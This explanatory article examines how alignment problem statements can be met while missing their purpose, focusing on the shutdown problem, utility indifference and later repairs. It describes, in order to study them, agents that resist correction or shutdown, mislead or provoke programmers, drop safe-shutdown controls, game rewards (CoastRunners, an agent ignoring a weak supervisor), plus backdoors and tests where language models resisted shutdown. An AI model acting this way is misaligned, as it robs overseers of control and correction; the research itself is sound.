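# Solutions That Meet an Alignment Problem Statement but Miss Its Purpose

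## What it means to meet a problem statement and miss its purpose

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it similarly on the website of a fund it runs for alignment research. The field focuses mainly on future systems, more powerful than today's, that would act on their own where mistakes would do serious damage. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the fund, writes on the site that the general goals may be simple to state but that making them concrete will take much more research.

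Part of the difficulty is that nobody can measure alignment directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that no one can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and then watch whether it does. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of whether a model answers honestly, or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far a result on the stand-in applies to the original worry. By the time a worry reaches the rest of the field, it has usually become a definition, a theorem to prove, or a score to raise.

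### Why researchers turn worries into problems for others

Much of the skill that alignment needs belongs to people who work in other fields. In May 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI published a plan for recruiting them. The team takes a proposed method for making AI safe and sketches a safety case, the full argument that would show the method works. It then looks for gaps in the sketch, phrases as many as it can as well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, and funds specialists in those fields to solve them. The team thought the problems it had already identified could occupy ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment. It also said that most of these problems are modular, so a solver can understand one without knowing the whole argument it came from. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects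 in the first round, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million.

AI agents now work on such problems too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue for handing well-specified problems to machines, because time people spend on them is time not spent on vaguer questions that need human judgement more.

A drawback of modularity is that a solver who can work from the statement alone doesn't need to know why it was written, and so may not notice when a solution doesn't help the people who asked for it.

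### Statement, purpose and degenerate solution

A problem statement is a written condition, formal or semi-formal, that a solution must satisfy. Its purpose is the worry or goal that motivated it. Most papers don't separate the two, but UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for theorists, gives each entry a "Problem summary" followed by a passage headed "Why this matters".

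One UK AISI entry concerns backdoors, which are modifications that make an AI system behave differently on a particular trigger input and may be impossible to detect until the trigger arrives. The worry is that a system could behave well throughout testing and do harm once people rely on it. One of its subproblems is to find a "natural" class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Roughly, this means that a defender can catch a planted trigger with a reasonable amount of computation, but no efficient method can learn the functions from examples. A mathematician could solve this subproblem by exhibiting such a class, and a company about to release a model would still be unable to tell whether it contained a backdoor. UK AISI offers the subproblem as one step among many, so this gap is not a defect in it.

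Tasks like this one are close to crisp. A task is crisp when experts can verify success and agree on it, as with a proof or a piece of working code. It is fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses "number-go-up" for research where the main question is whether some crisp metric improved. Crisp tasks are easy to hand over, but whether a crisp result serves its purpose is often a fuzzy question. For example, the entry doesn't formally define the word "natural" in the backdoor subproblem. The word is presumably there to exclude classes contrived just to have the required property.

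A degenerate solution meets a problem statement for reasons unrelated to its purpose, as a contrived class would. Researchers who foresee such solutions often add requirements, called desiderata, that a solution should meet together. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five desiderata for an agent that must stop when someone presses a button. The researchers say that a solution must meet "at least" these, because they were not yet sure how to define the behaviour they wanted.

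### The oscillator that was a radio

The same paper uses an example from electronics to show how a solution can meet a specification but violate its intent. The experiment comes from Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Its timing usually depends on a capacitor, and large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any. He used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores many candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the best of them. Each candidate was a wiring of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and the algorithm tested every one in hardware rather than in simulation.

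A circuit earned points for the amplitude of its output, even if that output was only noise, because the algorithm had made no progress in preliminary runs that rewarded oscillation alone. It earned more points as its average frequency approached the target of 25 kilohertz, and more still if the frequency stayed constant. The apparatus took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, so each trial lasted 2 milliseconds, or about fifty cycles of the target signal. Below 60 hertz, a circuit earned points only for amplitude. Layzell chose that threshold so that the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply could not pass for oscillation.

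Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some circuits scored well, but when the experimenters examined them with an oscilloscope, they found a faint signal whose frequency jumped about. The circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The tracks of the printed circuit board acted as an aerial, and the radio signals stayed steady long enough, over 2 milliseconds, to earn a good score. Layzell had anticipated and blocked one stray signal, but not this one. Some of the working oscillators also stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost its mains connection, so a solution that serves its purpose in one room can fail in another.

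Analyzing a case like this requires identifying the condition, the evidence that the solution met it, and the evidence that the solution missed the purpose. Here the condition was the scoring formula, including the 2-millisecond window, and the score showed that the solution met it. The oscilloscope, which played no part in the scoring, showed that the solution missed the purpose. Evidence of a missed purpose is generally the hardest to find, because it has to come from outside the statement and authors seldom write down their purpose as carefully as their condition. Sometimes a measurement settles the question, but sometimes the only evidence is a critic's opinion of what the authors must have wanted, which deserves less weight.

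### Failures of other kinds

Proposed solutions often fail to meet the problem statement. Soares and colleagues begin with an obvious design for their agent and prove that it can violate either of two desiderata, depending on how they set one constant. After such a result, the solver needs to try again but has no reason to doubt the statement.

A solution may also be correct and do everything it was meant to do, but address a problem that mattered little. UK AISI's team warns that because it is hard to see which problems are most critical, researchers are drawn towards those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable. Choosing better problems would fix this, but it would not prevent degenerate solutions, which can arise even for the most important question in the field.

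This kind of failure most resembles reward hacking, in which an AI system achieves its goal by exploiting a flaw in the objective its designers gave it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them, many of them cases of reward hacking. In one, researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

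The loophole in CoastRunners was in a reward that designers gave a machine in training, whereas the loopholes discussed here are in problem statements that researchers wrote for one another. The solver may therefore be a person who is acting in good faith and fully understands the purpose. The answer may also enter the literature as a result, and others may build on it or conclude that the problem is closed. The evolved radio belongs with CoastRunners, since an algorithm was raising a score, but it is a useful example because its condition and its purpose are both easy to see.

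Reward hacking is harder to distinguish from meeting a problem statement but missing its purpose when the solver is an AI agent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and it ignored the weaker model entirely. This was reward hacking, but the score it raised was also a problem statement, which the researchers had written to represent the question of how people might supervise machines smarter than themselves. In that respect, the agent also met a problem statement but missed its purpose.

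### What different kinds of evidence can reveal

A proof or counterexample can show conclusively, for every system that fits the definitions, that a condition allows something it should exclude. But the definitions may not capture the concern that motivated them, and checking the proof by computer does not test whether they do. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (Zarncke, 2026) restated alignment problems as propositions in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. A commenter pointed out that one theorem, named after debate (a proposed method in which AI systems argue before a judge), was a trivial inequality between integers with suggestive variable names. Zarncke agreed that the name was misleading and that the theorem was not about the debate game.

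In a controlled experiment, researchers arrange the data so that they know what a method should find, then check whether it finds that or something else. This can show why a method scores well, at least on the models and data they tried. An open contest brings in people who don't share the assumptions behind the problem statement and may satisfy it in ways its writers never imagined, although somebody still has to judge the entries. Automated runs produce many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents raise a model's scores on several public tests of behaviour such as deception, with roughly 150 scored methods behind each best result. The gains carried over to a held-out test that the agents neither saw nor optimized. When the agents worked on a single test instead, the result did not generalize. Without a hidden check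 of this kind, more attempts mostly mean more chances to find a loophole.

### Agents that maximize expected utility

Several well-studied statements in alignment concern an idealized agent, and the mathematics behind it is short. A utility function, written U, gives every outcome a number, and better outcomes get higher numbers. An agent can seldom be sure what its action will lead to. For each action a, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome o by the probability p(o; a) of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

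EU(a) = Σ p(o; a) · U(o)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot has a utility of 10 for a parcel that arrives on time, 4 for one that arrives late and 0 for one that it loses. The main road gives a 50 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 50 per cent chance of arriving late. A shortcut gives an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 20 per cent chance of losing the parcel.

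- Main road: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- Short cut: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot takes the short cut. If the designers doubled every utility and added 3, the totals would become 17 and 19 and the robot would make the same choice. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do matter. If the owner thinks a lost parcel is far worse than a late one, and the designers should have entered −10 for a lost parcel, the short cut's total falls to 6 and the main road becomes the better choice. The robot has no access to the owner's opinion except through the numbers, so it cannot correct the designers' mistake.

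An agent that acts more than once reasons backwards. Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts, makes an observation, and acts again. For each possible observation, the agent works out which final action would have the highest utility. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given that it will make those choices later.

The agent judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose its programmers meant to give it a different function and want to correct the mistake. A future in which the agent pursues the new function will usually score worse by the old one, because the agent will no longer be working to raise the old score. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the correction, even if it knows what the programmers intended. For almost any utility function, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can usually score higher by continuing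 to run.

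## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues chose shutdown as their test case because switching a machine off is the crudest way to correct it. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs safety measures that break (or at least reports the damage), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. The shutdown problem, one small part of this, is to design a useful agent that stops when someone presses a button and neither prevents nor causes the press. The researchers did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents, but wanted a model simple enough for proofs that could teach them about correction in general.

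A simple program is easy to stop, but a more capable agent could consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. Soares and colleagues argue against adding a penalty to the utility function for each of these, because an agent penalized for deception may still gain from changing its programmers' beliefs, and so have a reason to search for ways of doing it that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a utility function that gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown.

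### The model and the five desiderata

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent's observation, o, shows which they did. The agent then takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. Its utility function, U(a1, o, a2), can depend on all three.

The designers have two functions from which to build U. The first, U_N, is the programmers' attempt to write down what they want the agent to do in normal operation. It may contain mistakes, which is the reason for having a button. The second, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single U that meets at least five desiderata:

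1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The last desideratum rules out a degenerate solution in which the agent satisfies the others by always shutting itself down at the first opportunity. Later formulations require less. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley's version keeps the requirements that agents obey the button and not interfere with it, while the original also called for agents to repair and preserve their safety measures.

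Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a satisfactory U_S, though they call this assumption unrealistic. For example, if an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues ask whether the two functions could be combined if that difficulty were solved.

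### Why simply joining the two functions fails

The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns utility c_high to shutting down and a lower utility, c_low, to doing anything else. After a press, the agent shuts down for any such pair of values. Before the press, though, it compares c_high with the utility it could get by carrying on, so the size of c_high affects its first action.

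Let V(a1) be the utility, according to U_N, that the agent expects from the first action a1 if nobody presses the button. Take a robot whose normal work has a V of 10, and suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. The robot could instead spend some effort misleading them. This lowers V to 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. If c_high is 2, the expected utilities are:

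- Work normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Mislead the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

The robot misleads them. Now suppose c_high is 20 and the robot can provoke the programmers into pressing the button. Provoking them also lowers V to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent.

- Work normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15
- Provoke a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9

Soares and colleagues prove the general version of each result. Their Theorem 1 covers actions that lower V but also make a press less likely. The agent prefers such an action whenever c_high is below a threshold equal to the action's V minus L × (p ÷ r), where L is the V lost by taking the action, p is the chance of no press under normal work, and r is the reduction in the chance of a press. For the robot this is 9 − 1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.4), or 7.75. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for actions that make a press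 more likely, and the robot starts provoking presses when c_high exceeds 10.25. The researchers regard an agent that wants its button pressed as potentially very dangerous, because if it cannot reach the button, it may do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

The robot works normally at values between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range depends on how much the robot loses by manipulating the programmers. If it loses only 0.01 instead of 1 by misleading or provoking them, the safe range shrinks to roughly 9.98 to 10.00. The only value that is safe for every size of loss is 10, exactly what the robot expects from its normal work.

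A fixed number can't stay equal to that expectation, because the expectation changes as the agent learns things. An agent has more to lose from a shutdown after winning a lottery and less after a setback. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the paper, illustrates this with a casino game. An attendant tosses a coin and hides it under a cloth. A blue box contains $100 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box contains $50. The player receives the red box if anyone presses a button in the next five minutes, and the blue box otherwise. While the coin is hidden, both boxes are worth $50 on average, so the player has no reason to touch the button. Once the attendant removes the cloth, the player should press the button if the coin shows tails and stop anyone else from pressing it if the coin shows heads. To keep the player indifferent,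 the attendant would have to change the contents of the red box whenever the player learned something.

### Deriving the correcting term

The idea of automatically adjusting the payoff comes from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes people who keep explosives beside an AI, ready to detonate them at the first sign that the AI is turning against humans. An intelligent AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong reasoned that if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. He proposed making the AI indifferent in this way by changing its utility function, without needing to understand the rest of that function.

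Utility indifference, in the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, adds a correcting term f(a1) to the shutdown utility:

U = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button

U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody does

For the agent to be indifferent, it must expect the same utility in both cases, whatever first action it takes. Writing E[ · | press; a1] for the average over the outcomes in which the agent takes a1 and somebody presses the button, the requirement is:

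E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1]

The correcting term depends only on the first action, so it is the same number in every outcome that the right-hand side averages over, and it can come out of the average:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)

Rearranging gives the formula:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first part of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected to gain if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its incentive to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to gain by shutting down, which removes its incentive to cause a press. If the robot expects 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, f is 10 − 3 = 7, and a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as carrying on.

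The designers can calculate f, although its definition looks circular. It depends on the expected value of U_S after a press, which depends on the agent's final action, and the agent chooses that action by maximizing U, which contains f. But f(a1) is the same whichever final action the agent takes, so it can't affect which one is best. The designers can therefore work out the final action from U_S alone and then calculate f. The same argument proves the paper's Theorem 3: after a press, the agent acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_S, and so it shuts down.

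If the shutdown button cannot be pressed after some action, the average utility over outcomes with a press is undefined. Armstrong recommended making the AI indifferent to the outcome of something like a quantum measurement, partly because the probability of that outcome would not fall to zero as the AI learned more. An agent that acts and observes many times also needs a separate bonus and penalty for every history it might have had up to each step.

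### The condition that the agent meets

The central result is Theorem 4, and its proof is short. Let q be the probability of a press after the first action a1. The agent's expected utility is a weighted average of the two cases:

EU(a1) = (1 − q) × E[U | no press; a1] + q × E[U | press; a1]

If nobody presses the button, U is just U_N, so the first expectation is V(a1). If somebody does, the expectation is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). Substituting the formula for f gives:

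E[U_S | press; a1] + V(a1) − E[U_S | press; a1] = V(a1)

Both cases are worth V(a1), and therefore:

EU(a1) = (1 − q) × V(a1) + q × V(a1) = V(a1)

The probability q has dropped out, so the agent picks the first action with the highest V, whatever its effect on the chance of a press. The robot now works normally, because that has a V of 10, while misleading and provoking the programmers each have a V of 9. It would still work normally even if manipulation lowered V by only a millionth of a unit and could turn a near-certain press into a very unlikely one.

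This solves the difficulty that Theorems 1 and 2 raised, for every U_N and U_S and every cost of manipulation. Someone who had only the formal part of the problem, with manipulation defined as it is in those theorems, could reasonably stop here. But Soares and colleagues had defined a manipulative action as one that lowers V while changing the chance of a button press, and they noted then that this definition was neither necessary nor sufficient. It can include harmless actions. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a new subagent is corrigible, which might make the programmers less inclined to press the button. The definition can also leave out plainly manipulative actions.

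### Managing the news

In the paper's counterexample, the agent observes both whether the button was pressed and how a coin landed. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails, regardless of the agent's second action. For its first action, the agent can either watch the coin or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin comes up tails.

If the agent only watches, the coin has no connection with the button. Knowing that nobody pressed it reveals nothing about the coin, so heads still has a probability of one half:

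V(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays untouched only when the coin lands heads. Among the outcomes with no press, heads is certain:

V(arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

By Theorem 4, each action's expected utility equals its V, so the agent builds the arm. If the coin then lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. The correcting term raises the agent's utility for that outcome to 10, as if the coin had landed heads.

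The arm does not affect the coin. Someone who cared about U_N and averaged over all outcomes, including those with a press, would get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as for watching. The programmers gain nothing, and half the time the agent shuts itself down for no reason they would recognize.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the arm raises V and so falls outside the formal definition of a manipulative action. The agent would build the arm even if doing so lowered U_N by 4 in every outcome, since V(arm) would then be 6, still better than 5. So an agent that won't give up any U_N to change how likely a press is will give up almost 5 units to control when the press happens.

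Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticize evidential decision theory, which recommends actions according to how good they would be as evidence about the world. The effect gets worse with longer odds. An agent could gamble on a one-in-a-million outcome, commit to having someone press its button in every other case, and value the gamble as if it were sure to win. The same reasoning can lead an agent to prevent presses. If an existing arm would press the button when a coin lands heads, the agent's V is 0 while the arm is there and 5 once it is gone, so the agent removes it. Likewise, if programmers would shut the agent down after something that U_N, perhaps mistakenly, counts as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button may commit to destructive behaviour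 after every disappointment, so that people press the button for it.

Armstrong had already discussed a lottery of this kind in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of his proposal. A commenter there described a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 99 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1, which is worth nothing on average. Someone made indifferent to dying could take the gamble and commit to dying after a loss, and the calculation would then give 99 whatever happened. Armstrong replied that his formula attaches indifference to a particular quantum event, and equates only worlds with the same history up to that event. If the AI has already lost the lottery, it has lost in both of the worlds being compared, so the trick fails. The commenter accepted this. The 2015 version leaves out the random event and depends on the button press itself, which an agent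 can arrange to coincide with other things. *Forum Digest* (2015), a summary of follow-up work, notes this difference, but adds that Armstrong's version can still be interpreted as distorting the agent's probabilities.

*Human Control* (2023) describes a similar failure without a mechanical arm. The AI's first action can influence a human overseer, who may then fail to request a shutdown they would have wanted. The utility-indifferent AI obeys whatever instruction it receives, but it chooses its first action to maximize its reward on the assumption that the human will not ask it to stop. The result is no better for the human than if the AI had shut down at the start.

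### Shutdown ability is worth nothing to the agent

The agent also fails the desideratum about building other agents. In the paper's example, the agent is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include code that halts the machines safely when the shutdown button is pressed, or leave this out and finish slightly sooner. Suppose that leaving it out gains 0.01 under U_N, and that U_S, which the programmers wrote with care, assigns 1,000 more units to a shutdown with working controls than to one in which the machines keep going.

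| | Machines that halt | Machines that don't halt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Expected U_S if somebody presses | 1,000 | 0 |
| Correcting term f | −900 | 100.01 |
| Expected U if somebody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Expected U overall | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent leaves the controls out. This loses 1,000 units of U_S if somebody presses the button, but it also reduces the penalty inside f by 1,000, which exactly cancels the loss. The agent still gets the extra 0.01 after a press, because the bonus inside f includes it. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers the action with the higher V, however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

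*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the logic with another casino game. The player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one the player receives. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. The player should put the whole $100 in the red box, because any money in the blue box is wasted. U_N corresponds to the red box and U_S to the blue one. The guide also considers an AI that controls drones. Its designers would want it to land them before shutting down, and they could write U_S to reward this. The AI would still not give up any U_N beforehand to make a safe landing possible, because the correcting term makes a careful shutdown and a reckless one equally good.

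The agent has the same attitude to its own code, and accepts a rewrite that makes it slightly faster but removes its response to the button. Armstrong, who invented the idea, observes in a companion paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button and might take it apart if it needed the materials. He concludes that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simpler version, in which the reward for shutting down equals whatever reward the agent expects once it has reached the point where someone might press the button. That agent may still have an incentive to avoid that point, or to turn itself into an agent that has no button.

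The right behaviour is harder to specify. An agent that maximizes U_N whenever nobody has pressed the button would take the extra 0.01, as the fifth desideratum seems to require, but doing so breaks the fourth. Soares and colleagues acknowledge the tension and ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on making sure it can still be shut down. They reject unlimited effort, because the agent might use up valuable resources checking this again and again, but they give no better answer. These two desiderata miss their purpose partly because nobody had yet worked out that purpose in enough detail to write it down.

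### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Both failures have the same cause. V averages over only the outcomes in which nobody presses the button, so an agent that ranks its first actions by V behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press it (Theorem 5 in the paper). Such a maximizer would conclude that the coin will land heads, since the arm presses the button on tails, and would see no point in spending anything on machines that respond to a press.

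The agent does not hold this false belief. It can predict correctly that the programmers will probably press the button, but the prediction has no influence on its first action. Others had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, but Armstrong thought that giving incorrect beliefs to a potentially superintelligent system could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Changing its values avoids the need for a false belief, though he recognized that the AI would act much as if it had one. He also noted that an indifferent agent that expects its values to change will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", but allowed that it might be undesirable.

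A different choice of f would not help, because only one f satisfies the equation once the designers have chosen U_N and U_S and required the two cases to have equal expected utility. They also cannot keep the good result without the bad one, because Soares and colleagues prove Theorem 6 by citing Theorem 4. The same correction makes the agent unwilling to give up anything for manipulation or for the ability to shut down.

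Researchers had already raised a version of this objection against the 2010 proposal. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article on the early attempts, describes that proposal as adding an offset to the shutdown utility. The offset is the best expected utility available from normal operation minus the best available from shutting down. The minus sign causes the trouble, and the article offers the maxim "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Yudkowsky and Fallenstein pointed out that an agent making a series of decisions must treat the offset in one of two ways. If it judges the future by today's offset, it will disapprove of its own later versions, which will use a different one. If it takes future offsets into account, anything that would make a shutdown go badly also raises the offset, so the agent loses no utility from the damage. An agent able to rewrite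 itself would not keep its shutdown function. The article therefore treats the 2010 formula as flawed. The 2015 correcting term has the same minus sign in front of the expected U_S, and Theorem 6 makes the objection precise.

Removing the minus sign does not stop the agent from managing the news. Arbital also describes an agent that gives normal operation a fixed weight of 75 per cent and shutdown a fixed weight of 25 per cent, regardless of how likely a press is. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every outcome without a press, and those outcomes still carry 75 per cent of the weight, so the agent behaves as though its commitment had deflected the asteroid.

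A commenter on the same article made a more basic criticism. They thought the motivation for studying corrigibility was the intuition that it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet understood. On that view, utility indifference treats symptoms and doesn't address the motivation at all, however well it works. This is one reader's opinion about what the research was for, but the 2015 paper supports it. Soares and colleagues write that ideally they would want a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, and that they were not close to formalizing this. The indifferent agent has no such understanding. Pressing the button gives it no reason to suspect that U_N was wrong, and the correcting term makes up for the lost opportunity to pursue U_N. An agent whose U met all five desiderata could still lack this understanding.

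### What the theorems cover

The counterexamples are conclusive for the agent the paper defines. They do not depend on particular programmers or a particular coin, and they arise even though the agent knows all the probabilities and calculates without error. They don't show that every way of combining U_N and U_S must fail, though Soares and colleagues say this seems possible for simple combinations of the form they studied. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, and they regard the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour as harder to fix. Later researchers have proposed repairs and disagree about whether the narrow problem now has a solution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

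The results concern ideal maximizers, and nobody tested a trained system for the 2015 paper. Using the formula requires a utility function that someone can find and edit. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one commenter objected that a real AI's utility calculation would probably not be a separate piece of code but would be spread over a huge number of inputs and internal calculations, leaving nowhere to attach a correction. Soares and colleagues expected that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs. Researchers now test trained models for shutdown behaviour. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into such a test, and it cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on unfinished tasks that lead some leading language models to resist shutdown. These experiments can reveal whether a particular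 model resists, but they do not test utility indifference, because developers did not build these models around a U_N, a U_S and a correcting term.

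## Later attempts to repair the shutdown statement

Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. Readers worked out the details in the comments on So8res (2014), *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, Soares's forum post presenting the research. Over the next decade, others changed the agent, the list of requirements, or the assumptions behind both.

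### Replacing a condition with an intervention

In the coin example, the original agent treats an untouched button as evidence that the coin landed heads. The repaired agent instead imagines setting the button to "not pressed" and leaving everything else alone. Setting the button doesn't change the coin, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

A commenter called lackofcheese, building on an idea from another called Karl, proposed this utility function:

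U = (1 − p) × U_N(a1, o, a2) + p × max U_S(a1, o, b) if nobody presses the button

U = p × U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) × max U_N(a1, o, b) if somebody does

The designers fix p in advance. Each "max" is the highest score any final action b could have earned under the function the agent is not using. That term doesn't depend on the agent's real final action, so the agent still pursues U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. When it picks its first action, it behaves as though the chance of shutdown were p, whatever the real chance is.

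The agent now has a reason to prepare for shutdown. In the earlier construction example, with p set to 0.1, machines that halt are worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, and machines that don't halt are worth 0.9 × 100.01 + 0.1 × 0, or about 90, so the agent installs the controls. Soares replied that a version of this method seemed to meet every desideratum in the paper. He was not very confident, because his team had taken a while to notice the problem of managing the news, and he expected this version to have undesirable properties too.

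Armstrong found a flaw in the same thread. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and a stranger asks the agent for 1 unit of U_N, promising 2 units in return if the button's signal reads "not pressed". The agent pays because it evaluates the deal as if the signal will read "not pressed", which would give it a net gain of 1 unit, but it actually loses 1 unit. Soares found that the agent could refuse if the promise depended on whether people physically pushed the button, but would still pay if the promise depended on the signal itself. He agreed that the agent was open to blackmail, and described the obvious fix, making the agent disbelieve that anyone can act on the signal, as "horribly hacky".

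*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, calls this kind of design causal indifference and credits it to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. Carey and Everitt conclude that a causally indifferent agent prepares for a shutdown instruction and avoids building subagents that would ignore one, but has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. A human who doesn't know that something has gone wrong may never give the instruction.

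Other researchers extended indifference without changing its basic idea. *Human Control* describes interruptibility, from Laurent Orseau and Armstrong (2016), as a variant for agents that make a long sequence of decisions. It lists the method in a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke among those that give the agent a compensating reward after a button press.

### A safety layer for a car factory

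*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) adds a "safety layer" to the agent's reward function and tests it in a simulated car factory. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 for each one after that. Each electric car always earns 1. People press the button after six time steps unless the agent influences them. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

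Without the safety layer, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by one and a half steps or more, nobody ever pressed the button. Holtman could stop the lobbying by raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing a fixed reward for shutting down. Holtman followed Armstrong in having the agent calculate the balancing amount itself at the moment of the press.

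Holtman proved that the resulting agent meets all five desiderata, plus a sixth of his own, in a large class of simulated worlds that contain no force strong enough to break the safety layer. Unlike the 2015 agent, it has an incentive to protect the key parts of that layer. But he also reports that another of his papers describes an agent that is less corrigible than people would ideally like, even though it provably satisfies every desideratum. This is strong evidence that the list was incomplete, because Holtman had satisfied it and had good reason to defend it.

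Holtman thinks others have exaggerated the difficulty of the problem. In a later forum comment, Holtman describes the 2015 paper as a failed attempt to design an agent that meets useful criteria, and says the 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke has a correct design.

### Writing the human into the statement

The 2015 model represents the programmers only through the button, and has no variable for what they really want. *Human Control* adds the human's true utility, with zero as a neutral level. An agent solves the problem if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent achieves this if it meets three conditions, which they call shutdown instructability:

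- Obedience: the agent, along with any subagents, shuts down whenever the human asks.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever the available information shows that the human would be better off with one.
- Caution: the human's expected utility after a shutdown is never below zero.

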